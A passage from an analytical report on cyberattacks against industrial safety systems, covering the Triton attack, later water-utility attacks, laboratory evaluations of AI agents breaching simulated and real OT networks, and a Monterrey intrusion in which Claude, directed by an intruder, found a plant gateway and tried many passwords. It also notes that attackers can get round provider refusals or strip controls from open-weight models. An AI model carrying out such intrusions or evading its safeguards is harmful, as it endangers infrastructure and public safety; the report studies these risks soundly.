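The key switch is a physical lock on the controller. Engineers turn the key to "program" to load new logic and should turn it back to "run" afterward. According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in program mode. The ARC analysts thought that a key set to "run" would very likely have prevented the attack, but they could not be certain that the switch alone would have been enough.

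This finding matters most in the case for the threat from AI agents. Someone has to stand at the cabinet to turn the key, so an intruder on the network cannot turn it, however fast or knowledgeable. But the key gives no protection while staff make legitimate changes, or when they leave it in program mode. The published accounts do not explain why the keys at the Saudi plant stayed in that mode. If staff left them there to save the next engineer a walk, that would be a milder case of the habit seen at the alumina plant described earlier, where staff had disabled three safeguards to keep the slurry moving. The FBI's advice to audit keys and show an alarm on operators' screens addresses that habit.

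### Attribution, sanctions and the indictment

Iran was the first suspect. E&E News reports that investigators found signs that a group linked to the Iranian government had probed Petro Rabigh's networks, and Iran had an obvious motive to harm the Saudi oil industry. But Iranian hackers had little record of breaking into complicated industrial control networks, and other clues pointed to Russia.

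In October 2018 FireEye attributed the intrusion, with high confidence, to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a state-owned institute in Moscow. Part of its evidence was that someone had read public reports about Triton from an internet address registered to the institute. FireEye was less sure that the institute had built the malware. It said it had no specific evidence to prove or disprove this, and inferred the institute's role from its expertise and stated mission.

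On 23 October 2020 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (2020) sanctioned the institute for knowingly undermining cyber security on behalf of the Russian government. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, quoted the Treasury as saying that the institute had built "customized tools that enabled the attack".

A grand jury in Washington returned an indictment in June 2021, which prosecutors unsealed on 24 March 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* names Evgeny Gladkikh, a 36-year-old programmer at the institute. Prosecutors accuse him of conspiring to damage an energy facility and attempting to damage one, charges that each carry up to 20 years in prison, and of conspiring to commit computer fraud. They allege that the conspirators designed Triton so that the refinery could run unsafely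 while appearing to run normally, and that a fault in the malware's deployment caused both shutdowns. A court has yet to test these allegations. CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware* reported that the Treasury imposed further sanctions a week later on the institute, its director, its deputy director and Gladkikh. The government also offered $10 million for information leading to Gladkikh's capture.

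Early on, people blamed a state partly because they thought Triton must have been expensive to develop. A Schneider Electric executive spoke in 2018 of attackers with "unlimited resources", and the malware worked only on the controller model and software version installed at the plant. Later in 2018, Di Pinto, Dragoni and Carcano of the security firm Nozomi Networks concluded that Triton had probably taken less skill and money to build than people first thought. The attribution to Russia still stands because it also rests on other evidence, but their finding weakens the reassuring idea that only a state could carry out such an attack again.

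### What the intruders wanted

An attacker may interfere with a safety system either to trip the plant or to stop it from tripping when it should. The ARC analysts argued that the effort spent on the safety controllers suggests the second aim, because an attacker who only wants a shutdown can cause one more easily through the ordinary control system. The indictment makes the same claim, and FireEye judged in 2017 that the activity was consistent with a state "preparing for an attack".

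This reasoning explains the malware better than it explains the intruders' plan. On the public evidence, they had prepared at most half of a destructive attack. Disabling a safety system does no harm until the process also leaves its safe range and the remaining safeguards fail. Gutmanis described the worst case at the plant as a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and an explosion. But the intruders had not tampered with the process controllers, and Miller and colleagues saw no sign that they had used their foothold there to study the process.

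They may have meant to prepare the other half later. E&E News's sources believed that the intruders wanted to keep access to the safety controllers and wait for the right moment. Some observers suggested instead that the plant was a convenient place to practise before moving on to other targets. Russia's relations with Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, so a deliberate disaster there would have been an odd choice. Both explanations fit the intruders' long, quiet presence in the networks without assuming that anyone had decided to blow up the refinery.

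### A second victim and later probing

In April 2019 Miller and colleagues announced that Mandiant was responding to an intrusion by the same group at a second critical infrastructure facility. They did not say where the facility was or what it made. The group had used new custom tools there, and the Mandiant team thought there was a good chance the group was, or had been, in other networks. Some of its tools dated from 2014, but FireEye had never seen any of them before these investigations.

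It is unclear how far the group got at the second facility. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attacks Another Victim* (2019) reported that Mandiant had found the Triton attack code installed there, but Mandiant's article confirms only the intrusion and the new tools. CERT-EU's summary states that the group reached the safety system's engineering workstation there, but it bases this on the ambiguous passage about the year-long presence. Mandiant's staff had seen the evidence and chose more cautious wording, so the second case is better counted as an intrusion by the Triton group than as a second attack on an SIS.

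Prosecutors allege that the group also researched American refineries between February and July 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers. The Treasury said in 2020 that the attackers were reported in 2019 to be probing at least 20 American electric utilities for weaknesses. E&E News reported that they had moved on to companies that make industrial equipment. In March 2022 the FBI warned that the institute was still targeting the energy sector worldwide. Schneider Electric had fixed its product by then, but older controllers remained in use, and the FBI thought that attackers could design a similar attack against other makes of SIS.

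None of this activity is known to have reached another safety controller. Attackers probe a utility to find a way in, and the Saudi case suggests that after gaining access to an office network, they can need months of work before they first change a safety system.

### Later cases that involve safety logic

The closest later case comes from water utilities. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a campaign against industrial control systems that owners had left reachable from the internet. American agencies tie the CyberAv3ngers group to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and to the Unitronics attacks of 2023. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises the findings. The intruders changed or deleted control logic and altered the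 values on operators' screens. Citing CISA, Unit 42 adds that they rewrote "control and safety logic", which degraded alarms and left staff unable to see or control parts of the process.

This is a serious development, but "safety logic" covers more than an SIS. A small waterworks may have no separate safety system. The rule that stops a pump when a tank is full, for example, can be a few lines in the same PLC that runs the pump. An intruder who takes over that PLC controls both the pump and its protection. The published summary mentions internet-exposed PLCs but does not describe an attack on a separate SIS, so the campaign should not be counted with Triton as an attack on such a system. The distinction matters little to the people who depend on the waterworks, because the intruders could change the protection that was there to stop an accident.

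The intruders also needed less than the Triton group to do this. They used no custom malware, and Unit 42 thinks they probably connected with engineers' standard software. They did not have to cross from an office network into a plant network and then a safety network, because the owners had made the controllers directly reachable. The difficulty of the Saudi attack is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to alter protection at a site that never separated it from control.

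*NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the August 2026 American advisory on Siemens controllers also covers safety models. However, the agencies described mainly reconnaissance and testing, and an attacker who targets a controller has not necessarily compromised it.

### How much one case can support

The public record contains one confirmed attack on a separate SIS, a second intrusion by the same group that may have come close to one, and a campaign that altered safety logic in ordinary controllers. Triton showed that intruders can reach a safety controller from the internet and change what it does. A safety case that still omits this possibility is wrong, although engineers could treat it as theoretical before 2017.

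Triton provides almost no evidence about how often such an attack would lead to an accident. Even if attacks of this kind caused accidents 95 percent of the time, a single attempt would have a 5 percent chance of ending harmlessly, so one harmless case cannot rule out any accident rate up to 95 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Triton was also not a full attempt, because the intruders never tried to push the process out of its safe range. Nobody has publicly tested whether they could have done so or whether the relief valves would have held.

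The Triton case is also only weak evidence that attacks on safety systems are rare. Investigators missed the malware when it first malfunctioned and found it because it malfunctioned again. If it had worked as intended, the plant would have kept running and staff would have had no reason to look for it. Similar malware without the bug is less likely to have been discovered. However, few groups have shown interest in safety controllers, and each attack must be tailored to a particular installation, so there is no good reason to assume that there are many hidden cases. The public record does not show whether there has been one attack or several.

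The Triton attack failed because of errors in the attackers' code, as did the 2016 attempt to disable protective equipment in Ukraine. These failures suggest that it is hard to write software that works reliably on unfamiliar protective equipment, at least on the first attempt. But programmers can correct errors, and better tools help them do so faster. If AI agents make attackers' software more reliable, they will remove the obstacle that stopped both attacks. The agents would not supply the knowledge of the process that the Triton intruders apparently never gathered, and they could not turn a physical key.

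## Controlled tests of AI agents on industrial systems

In 2026, several organisations ran laboratory tests of how far AI agents get in an attack on an industrial system. Their results range from failure to a perfect score, mostly because they set the models very different tasks. Some asked only for a plan of attack, others gave the model a simulated network to cross, and one let it move a robotic arm.

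### Crossing a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, runs some of its tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for trying out attack and defence. One range, Cooling Tower, contains a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Another, The Last Ones, contains a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model starts with access to the network and has to link the steps into one long operation.

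AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing power a model used during its attempt added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no levelling off. An attacker can therefore get further with the same model by spending more, although each additional gain of the same size costs about twice as much as the one before.

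In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic had announced that month. It was the first model to finish the corporate range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI estimates the same work would take a person 20 hours. Neither Mythos Preview nor any earlier model finished Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview got stuck in that range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

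AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and the rise from three to six on the corporate range could easily be luck. Completing Cooling Tower is firmer evidence of progress, because one success is enough to show that a model can do it.

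A small gain at each step of an attack can produce a large gain in completed attacks, which helps explain how a range can go from unsolved to solved within weeks. Suppose that all seven steps were equally hard and that success at one did not affect the next. A model that succeeded at each step 84 percent of the time would complete the attack about three times in ten, since 0.84 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.3. At 95 percent a step, it would finish about seven times in ten. The real steps are not equally hard, as the April result showed, but small gains across them can still have a large combined effect.

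The same arithmetic can help a defender. An eighth step that succeeded only one time in ten would cut the model's overall success rate from 70% to 7%, if the model got only one try at that step. In AISI's ranges, a model gets many tries. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and the model can use most of them on failed attempts that nobody notices. AISI therefore limited its April conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

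AISI has since built a harder range. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten it. *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (Benchmark.pl, 2026) gives the range's name as Zero Energy and the time as five hours. Its headline, which translates as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours", is misleading because the models broke into a test network, not a system that Britain relies on. The range's name suggests an energy company but doesn't establish that the range contained controllers or a safety system, so the result is best treated as evidence about intrusion in general. It also suggests that the spring scores on Cooling Tower are already out of date.

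### From the perimeter to a robotic arm

Booz Allen, a large American consultancy and government contractor, tested AI models on real equipment rather than simulated controllers. In an isolated laboratory in Virginia, it connected hundreds of IT and operational technology (OT) devices, including controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm, in layered zones like those of a working factory. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that the models were given the boundaries of the networks but no engineering documents or advice about OT. They met all eight attack objectives. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

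In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach of the outer perimeter to the control network. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) gives the same figure. It is not an average, and it excludes anything an attacker would have to do to breach the perimeter. It is still far shorter than the 11 days that the intruders at the small Polish heat plant spent on preparation. However, those intruders were navigating a real plant and had a reason to avoid detection, whereas detection has no consequences for a model in a laboratory.

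Pogorelec adds that the models relied mostly on the devices' ordinary functions and on default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. The models saved time, because one run combined work that would previously have taken several specialists days. A plant that has changed its default passwords would presumably take longer to compromise, though the models often switched methods when something blocked them. Anthropic saw similar behaviour from a much weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, in a simulation in summer 2025. One of the tools the researchers supplied sometimes failed, and after one such failure the model used a different known technique for the same purpose.

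Some barriers in Booz Allen's laboratory held for a while. Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or triggered alerts about unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and on one run a setting on the equipment blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. That setting resembles the key switch on the Saudi safety controllers, since both must be changed at the machine rather than over the network. An alert has no effect until someone acts on it, and 16 minutes gives a night shift little time to notice it, believe it and decide to cut a connection.

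For safety, Booz Allen had the models pause for a person's approval before anything physical happened. This rule provides little evidence of what the models could have done without it, since a criminal using the same model would approve the action or not ask for the pause. But because of the rule, the test did not show an agent causing physical effects entirely by itself.

In one test, a single foothold in the supervisory software gave a model access to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. The model worked out that it could send them commands while showing false information on the operators' screens, in which case an operator relying on those screens would no longer be an independent layer of protection. In another test, a model identified a protective relay, which trips circuit breakers during an electrical fault, as critical to safety without being told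 what it was for. It devised an approach that might, under the right conditions, have given it control of the relay. The attackers in Ukraine in 2016 had a similar idea and failed to make it work, so carrying out such an approach may be considerably harder than devising it.

Moving a robotic arm also takes less understanding than damaging a chemical process, because almost any command moves the arm once a model controls it. None of the reported objectives involved getting a process past its shutdown system and relief valves, so they are more like the shutdowns in Poland than an explosion.

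### Which model, and what software around it

Booz Allen had run a broader test a month earlier, trying 18 American and Chinese models on an ordinary network. It announced that a leading model could carry out an intrusion from first access to full control without human guidance (Booz Allen, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that only Claude Mythos finished, but that a cheap piece of added software then closed the gap between it and the others.

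A harness is software that passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results, keeps notes and prompts the model to continue when it stalls. A ranking of models tested with one simple harness is therefore a weaker guide than it appears to what attackers can do, because an attacker can write a better harness. That ability also weakens any defence that depends on keeping only the best model from attackers.

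Refusals also make the rankings harder to interpret. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), which the firm updated on 28 October, averages a score for how far a model gets through an intrusion by itself and a score for how well it finds flaws in real software. Every leading American provider in the index now restricts autonomous attacks by training the model to refuse, screening its use or requiring special authorisation. A model that refuses to attack may still find flaws for someone else to use. A low score for attacks can therefore reflect the provider's policy more than the model's ability. In that case, an attacker who gets round the policy will have a more capable model than its score indicates.

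### Plans on paper

The security company Frenos tested whether models could plan an attack on an industrial system, without having them carry it out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective. Three of the ten succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent.

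If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252. Chance could then shift a score of 90 percent by about four percentage points either way, and a score near 30 percent by about six. The gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance. The weaker models may have been worse at the task or refused more often, or Frenos's harness may have suited some models better than others. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check these explanations. Its co-founder Harry Thomas said that the harness was relatively simple and that a better one could have raised the scores.

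Real intruders, such as the groups Voltzite and Azurite, have had to steal the kind of information that Frenos supplied. Frenos's test is a fair imitation of the stage after the theft, when intruders plan how to use what they have. It indicates that the best models could do much of that planning for them, but not that an attacker without the information would get as far.

A plan that looks complete can also fail if the plant's configuration is not what the planner expected. A 90 percent success rate at planning is therefore a rough upper limit on how often such plans would work, and the true rate could be much lower.

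An earlier contest, the "capture the flag" competition that Dragos holds for OT specialists, measured narrower skills. Teams solve puzzles and collect a hidden piece of text as proof of each solution. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Spanish firm Alias Robotics, describes how the firm's own AI system finished among the top ten in 2025. According to the paper, the contest tests malware analysis, network forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Investigators need these skills at least as much as intruders do. The result shows that an AI system could compete with human specialists on industrial material before the models of 2026 existed. However, the puzzles have known solutions, and a wrong answer has no effect on a working plant.

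AISI makes the same distinction, using puzzles to test individual skills and ranges to test whether a model can combine them. No model had solved any of its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them in April 2026, but it did not complete the Cooling Tower range.

### Adapting an attack to another controller

Repeating the Triton attack at another plant would probably require adapting it to different controllers, so it matters how much of that work AI can do. In September 2026, the security company Forescout published an experiment on this, using an ordinary controller rather than a safety controller. Its researchers used Claude to adapt a working attack from Forescout's earlier research to a related controller.

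ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that the work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in AI fees. It let the researchers run their own code on the second controller. The fees come to about $63 an hour, which is cheap for specialist labour, but they exclude the researchers' time and the earlier work on the original attack.

The researchers had to steer the AI throughout. They switched to a stronger model partway, redirected the AI when it reached dead ends and told it what to focus on. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Daniel dos Santos, who heads the research team, as saying that the AI did not do the job entirely autonomously. Once it had solved the main difficulty, it produced two working versions in 12 minutes. It then tried to improve them and ruined the controller.

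An attacker who wants to stay hidden for months, as the Triton group did, must avoid ruining a controller, because an unexplained failure brings in engineers. Such an attacker needs a spare controller to practise on. One who wants only to cause disruption may not mind breaking equipment. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. More attempts by less careful attackers could therefore do damage even if the AI's success rate stayed the same.

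*AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports Forescout's view that the difficulty, cost and expertise involved make easier routes more attractive to attackers for now. That fits the Unitronics attacks of 2023, which needed no new software. However, Forescout's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on AISI's corporate range, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. A stronger model might have needed less help, but nobody has published a repeat of the experiment with one.

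### Defenders, safety systems and sellers

The table compares the tests that involved industrial systems or industrial material.

| Tester and date | What it measured | Result | Active defenders | Safety system | Does the tester sell defences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, May 2026 | Seven-step attack on a simulated industrial network | 3 of 10 attempts | None | No SIS reported | No |
| Booz Allen, October 2026 | Access to controllers and movement of real equipment | 8 of 8 objectives | Security software, but no reported human response | Protective relay; no SIS reported | Yes |
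| Frenos, October 2026 | Planning only | About 90% for three models, 5.2% for the weakest whose score is public | None, as nobody carried out the plans | None in operation | Yes |
| Forescout, September 2026 | Adapting a known attack to one controller | Success with much human help; device ruined | None reported | No SIS reported | Yes |
| Alias Robotics, 2025 | Puzzles in Dragos' contest | Top ten | None | None in operation | Yes, and it entered its own product |

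None of these results shows an agent defeating a separate safety instrumented system. The tests therefore provide evidence about how quickly an attacker might reach the ordinary controllers and how much skill that takes, but almost none about whether the safeguards behind those controllers would hold. Testing this would require a physical process with working safeguards and a tester willing to let some of them fail. That would be expensive but possible, since engineers already test relief valves and shutdown systems on rigs.

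The lack of active defenders probably inflates the scores, though the published results don't show by how much. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges. In a defended network, each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice, so an agent that needs twenty tries may be stopped before it succeeds. The tests also understate what the models can do in some respects, because they use simple harnesses and limited budgets, and the best models change every few months. These errors work in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

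Four of the five testers sell products or services that an alarming result helps to sell. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 completed assessments of industrial security, and the firm announced its September test together with a new product against AI attackers. This does not make its measurements wrong, since it is easy to tell whether a robotic arm moved. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which objectives a firm chooses, how well it protects the testbed and which runs it puts in the headline. The 16-minute figure, for example, is true but hard to interpret without the times of the other runs.

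AISI sells no products, and its tests are the easiest to interpret because it publishes the number of attempts and describes what its ranges lack. Its result on the industrial range is also the most modest of the 2026 results that involved a whole network. The five months between the tests probably explain part of the difference from Booz Allen's perfect score, and the equipment may explain another part, because default passwords make a network easier to cross. The public figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

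### How fast the models improve

To track progress over time, AISI estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of security task the model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate that multiplies it by 5.9 in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

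The estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each of the earlier models in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The longest tasks are a greater weakness. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI timed few experts on them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the limited budget, so the tasks can show that its horizon is long but not how long.

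METR, an American non-profit organisation, produces similar estimates for software engineering. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months at 80 percent reliability, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives METR's own more recent figure of about 3.6 months. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, and it has added harder tasks, so the drop from 4.2 to 3.6 months does not by itself prove acceleration. Although the two organisations use different tasks, both estimate that horizons double roughly every four or five months or faster.

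None of these figures is a doubling time for attacks on industrial plants. AISI had only two ranges in May and left both out of the calculation. The closest thing to an industrial trend is Cooling Tower, which went from unsolved in April to 3 of 10 in May, and two points a month apart are a poor basis for a forecast. Some of the work in a plant will also not speed up at the same rate. An agent can read a thousand pages of process documents in minutes, but if it needs to see how the plant behaves during a start-up, it has to wait for one.

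### How far open-weight models lag

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Refusals, screening and special authorisation offer little protection once an attacker has the model on a private computer, because the attacker can retrain it or remove the controls. A provider's restrictions can therefore delay attackers for roughly as long as the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

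The research group Epoch AI put that lag at six to seven months for cyber security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed model could manage tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as a model that far behind could. This conversion is rough because the two groups measured different things. The open-weight model would still be more capable than any model that existed a year earlier.

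In Frenos's tests of industrial planning, the strongest foreign open-weight model produced a successful plan in 36.2 percent of attempts and the strongest American one in 5.2 percent, compared with about 90 percent for the three best models overall. But the foreign model scored slightly higher than all three of the weaker models that Frenos classed as frontier. With about 250 attempts per model, chance could explain its lead over the best of those three, but probably not its lead over the worst. The labels "open-weight" and "frontier" therefore do not reliably indicate what a particular model can do in a plant. A better harness might also narrow the gap between open-weight models and the best ones, as one did in Booz Allen's network test.

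Mythos Preview first completed Cooling Tower in May 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate applies to that range, an open-weight model should be able to complete it by about the end of the year. No published test has confirmed or refuted this. That is little time for a plant to replace a controller or rebuild a network, because it may have no maintenance shutdown in those months.

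## Observed intrusions in which attackers used AI

By January 2026, at least one attacker had used commercial AI models to look for a way into an industrial network. The target was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, a large city in northern Mexico. The AI found a possible route to the utility's controls but did not get through. The case is unusually well documented because investigators recovered much of the attacker's material.

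### The Monterrey water utility

The utility was one victim of a larger campaign. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder compromised several Mexican government organisations and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, stole hundreds of millions of records on citizens. In late February, Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files, and it asked Dragos to help analyse those that concerned the utility. Dragos reviewed more than 350 of them, mostly attack scripts that AI had written, and published its report on 6 May (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, Infosecurity Magazine).

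Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the intruder divided the work between AI models. After compromising the utility's office network in January, the intruder told Claude, Anthropic's model, to gather intelligence across it. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the software for it, and revised the software when something failed. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. Gambit says that AI did the vast majority of the technical work in the campaign as a whole, but that several of the victim organisations were hacked manually.

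The intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment and had not mentioned it to Claude. While surveying the network, Claude found a server that passes data between the plant and the office and has a web page for monitoring and controlling equipment. It recognised the page as a gateway to industrial systems and rated it a valuable target. Dragos says this happened within hours of the intruder gaining access to the office network. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried many passwords on the login page, but all of them failed. Dragos saw no sign that the intruder had reached the controls.

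Some of Dragos' wording overstates this evidence. Its download page, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, advertises the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment" alongside the company's monitoring platform. Its article also describes a "viable" route to the industrial network, although the route ended at a login page that rejected every password. "Attempted attack" would be more accurate. Dragos is more careful elsewhere in the article, where it says that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure and that current models give them no new industrial capabilities.

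Claude needed little industrial knowledge to make its discovery. A specialist would have recognised the page at once, and the manufacturer's manual explains what the product does. Predicting what happens in a drainage system when a particular pump stops takes different knowledge, and nothing in the case suggests that Claude or the intruder had it.

The discovery still matters because most people who break into office networks are not industrial specialists and might have overlooked the server. Ransomware gangs hit about 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025. If AI tools led intruders to try to access the control systems at 1% of them (a hypothetical figure), there would be 33 more attempts a year. That would be a large increase because few groups now target industrial systems.

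Dragos also reports that Claude produced software quickly. Its main program for the campaign grew to 17,000 lines, and a second program, for controlling compromised machines, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of such work to hours. Nobody timed a human team on the same job, so the amount of time saved is a judgement, but it is hard to doubt that AI sped up the work. All of this software drew on publicly known methods for attacking ordinary computers.

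A password stopped the attempt, but a newer model might have left the login page and looked for another way in. The intrusion took place about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the models that Booz Allen tested in the autumn often switched methods when blocked.

### The August advisory on Siemens controllers

The Monterrey case is evidence about attackers' use of AI against office networks. The US government says attackers also use AI to write software for industrial controllers. On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) jointly issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which warned that unidentified attackers were studying Siemens controllers at American sites and testing ways to compromise them. The most targeted sectors include chemical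 plants, manufacturing, energy, water, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

According to the agencies, the attackers used AI to turn public information about the controllers into working attack scripts, revise the scripts quickly and adapt to defences. They disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The agencies believe this changes what attackers can do, "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required".

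They give no figures for that reduction. The closest public measurement is the eight and a half hours that Forescout's specialists needed to adapt an attack with Claude's help. Their task was probably harder than that of the attackers in the advisory, who rely on flaws that are already public and on controllers with weak or missing passwords. AI is likely to reduce the need for expertise most in this easier work.

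The agencies judge that the activity is likely reconnaissance, meant to develop capabilities and prepare for later disruption. The attackers test their methods on particular controllers and read data from them to learn about the sites. The agencies also list possible consequences, including injuries if someone interferes with interlocks or emergency shutdown systems, but the advisory does not report that any of them has happened. The agencies' statement that "this is not a theoretical risk" is correct about the probing but is not evidence of an accident.

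Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the agencies name no attacker and do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. In Poland, CERT Polska described the odd comments that led it to suspect a language model. The American agencies may well have better evidence that they cannot publish, and unlike most sources on this subject, they have no product to sell. Their inference about intent, which they qualify with "likely", is less certain than their observation of the scripts. Someone who reads data from an exposed controller may be preparing an attack, but a curious amateur with an AI tool would do much the same.

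Even a patient attacker can learn only part of what matters from probing. An attacker can't tell from the numbers in a controller what they control, as Symantec's analysts found with Stuxnet. The plant's drawings can supply that missing information, so the document thefts Dragos saw in 2025 are at least as worrying as the probing in the advisory.

For a chemical company, the most useful point in the advisory may be the agencies' warning that contractors with remote access to a plant's controllers can leave the controllers exposed to the internet without the owner's knowledge.

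### The attacks on American water systems

In the summer of 2026, attackers disrupted plants at water systems across the United States. EPA (2026) and three other agencies had already warned on 7 April that attackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting controllers at American water systems and in some cases disrupting them. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February.

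The agencies updated their warning on 22 July. According to the security firm IOActive (2026), the update reported that attackers at one American site had changed a controller's program to disable safety shutdown and alarm functions, so that unsafe conditions could develop without the operators knowing. Unit 42's statement about rewritten "safety logic" probably refers to this case. It is the most serious act officials have described in the campaign, although they have publicly reported no accident resulting from it.

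Four days later a wave of attacks began in Minnesota, reaching more than 30 water systems over a Sunday and a Monday. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the attackers shut down the controls of the well and the treatment plant. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that this left the town with only the water in its tower, and that it asked residents to use less for a few hours. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) adds that workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump by hand. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost communication with its equipment until Tuesday, but crews kept the system going and the city reported no effect on water levels or quality.

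On 30 July the FBI and the EPA issued *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), which reported incidents in at least seven states. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Clayton County, near Atlanta, told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed. An analyst at WaterISAC, the water industry's organisation for sharing security information, said that some utilities had to operate their systems by hand for a sustained period.

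The attackers mostly locked operators out of the controllers. The harm depended on what each controller did. If it only reported readings, staff could no longer monitor part of the system, and if it ran a pump, the pump could stop. The FBI found that the outcome also depended on whether staff could switch to manual operation. An attacker can lock people out of a controller without knowing what it controls, so the varied effects do not show that anyone planned them for each site.

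Published counts of the victims measure different things. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports dozens of affected utilities in at least 12 states. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes CISA as having seen malicious activity against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in July. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* counts these systems as utilities, but one utility can own several exposed systems, and a targeted system did not necessarily stop working. Minnesota officials counted a community as affected once they had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone lost water.

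Even if all 100 systems were separate utilities, they would make up about 0.2 percent of the roughly 50,000 American water plants that serve communities year-round. The wave was still exceptional among industrial attacks. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets "at once with operational impact".

### Who attacked, and whether they used AI

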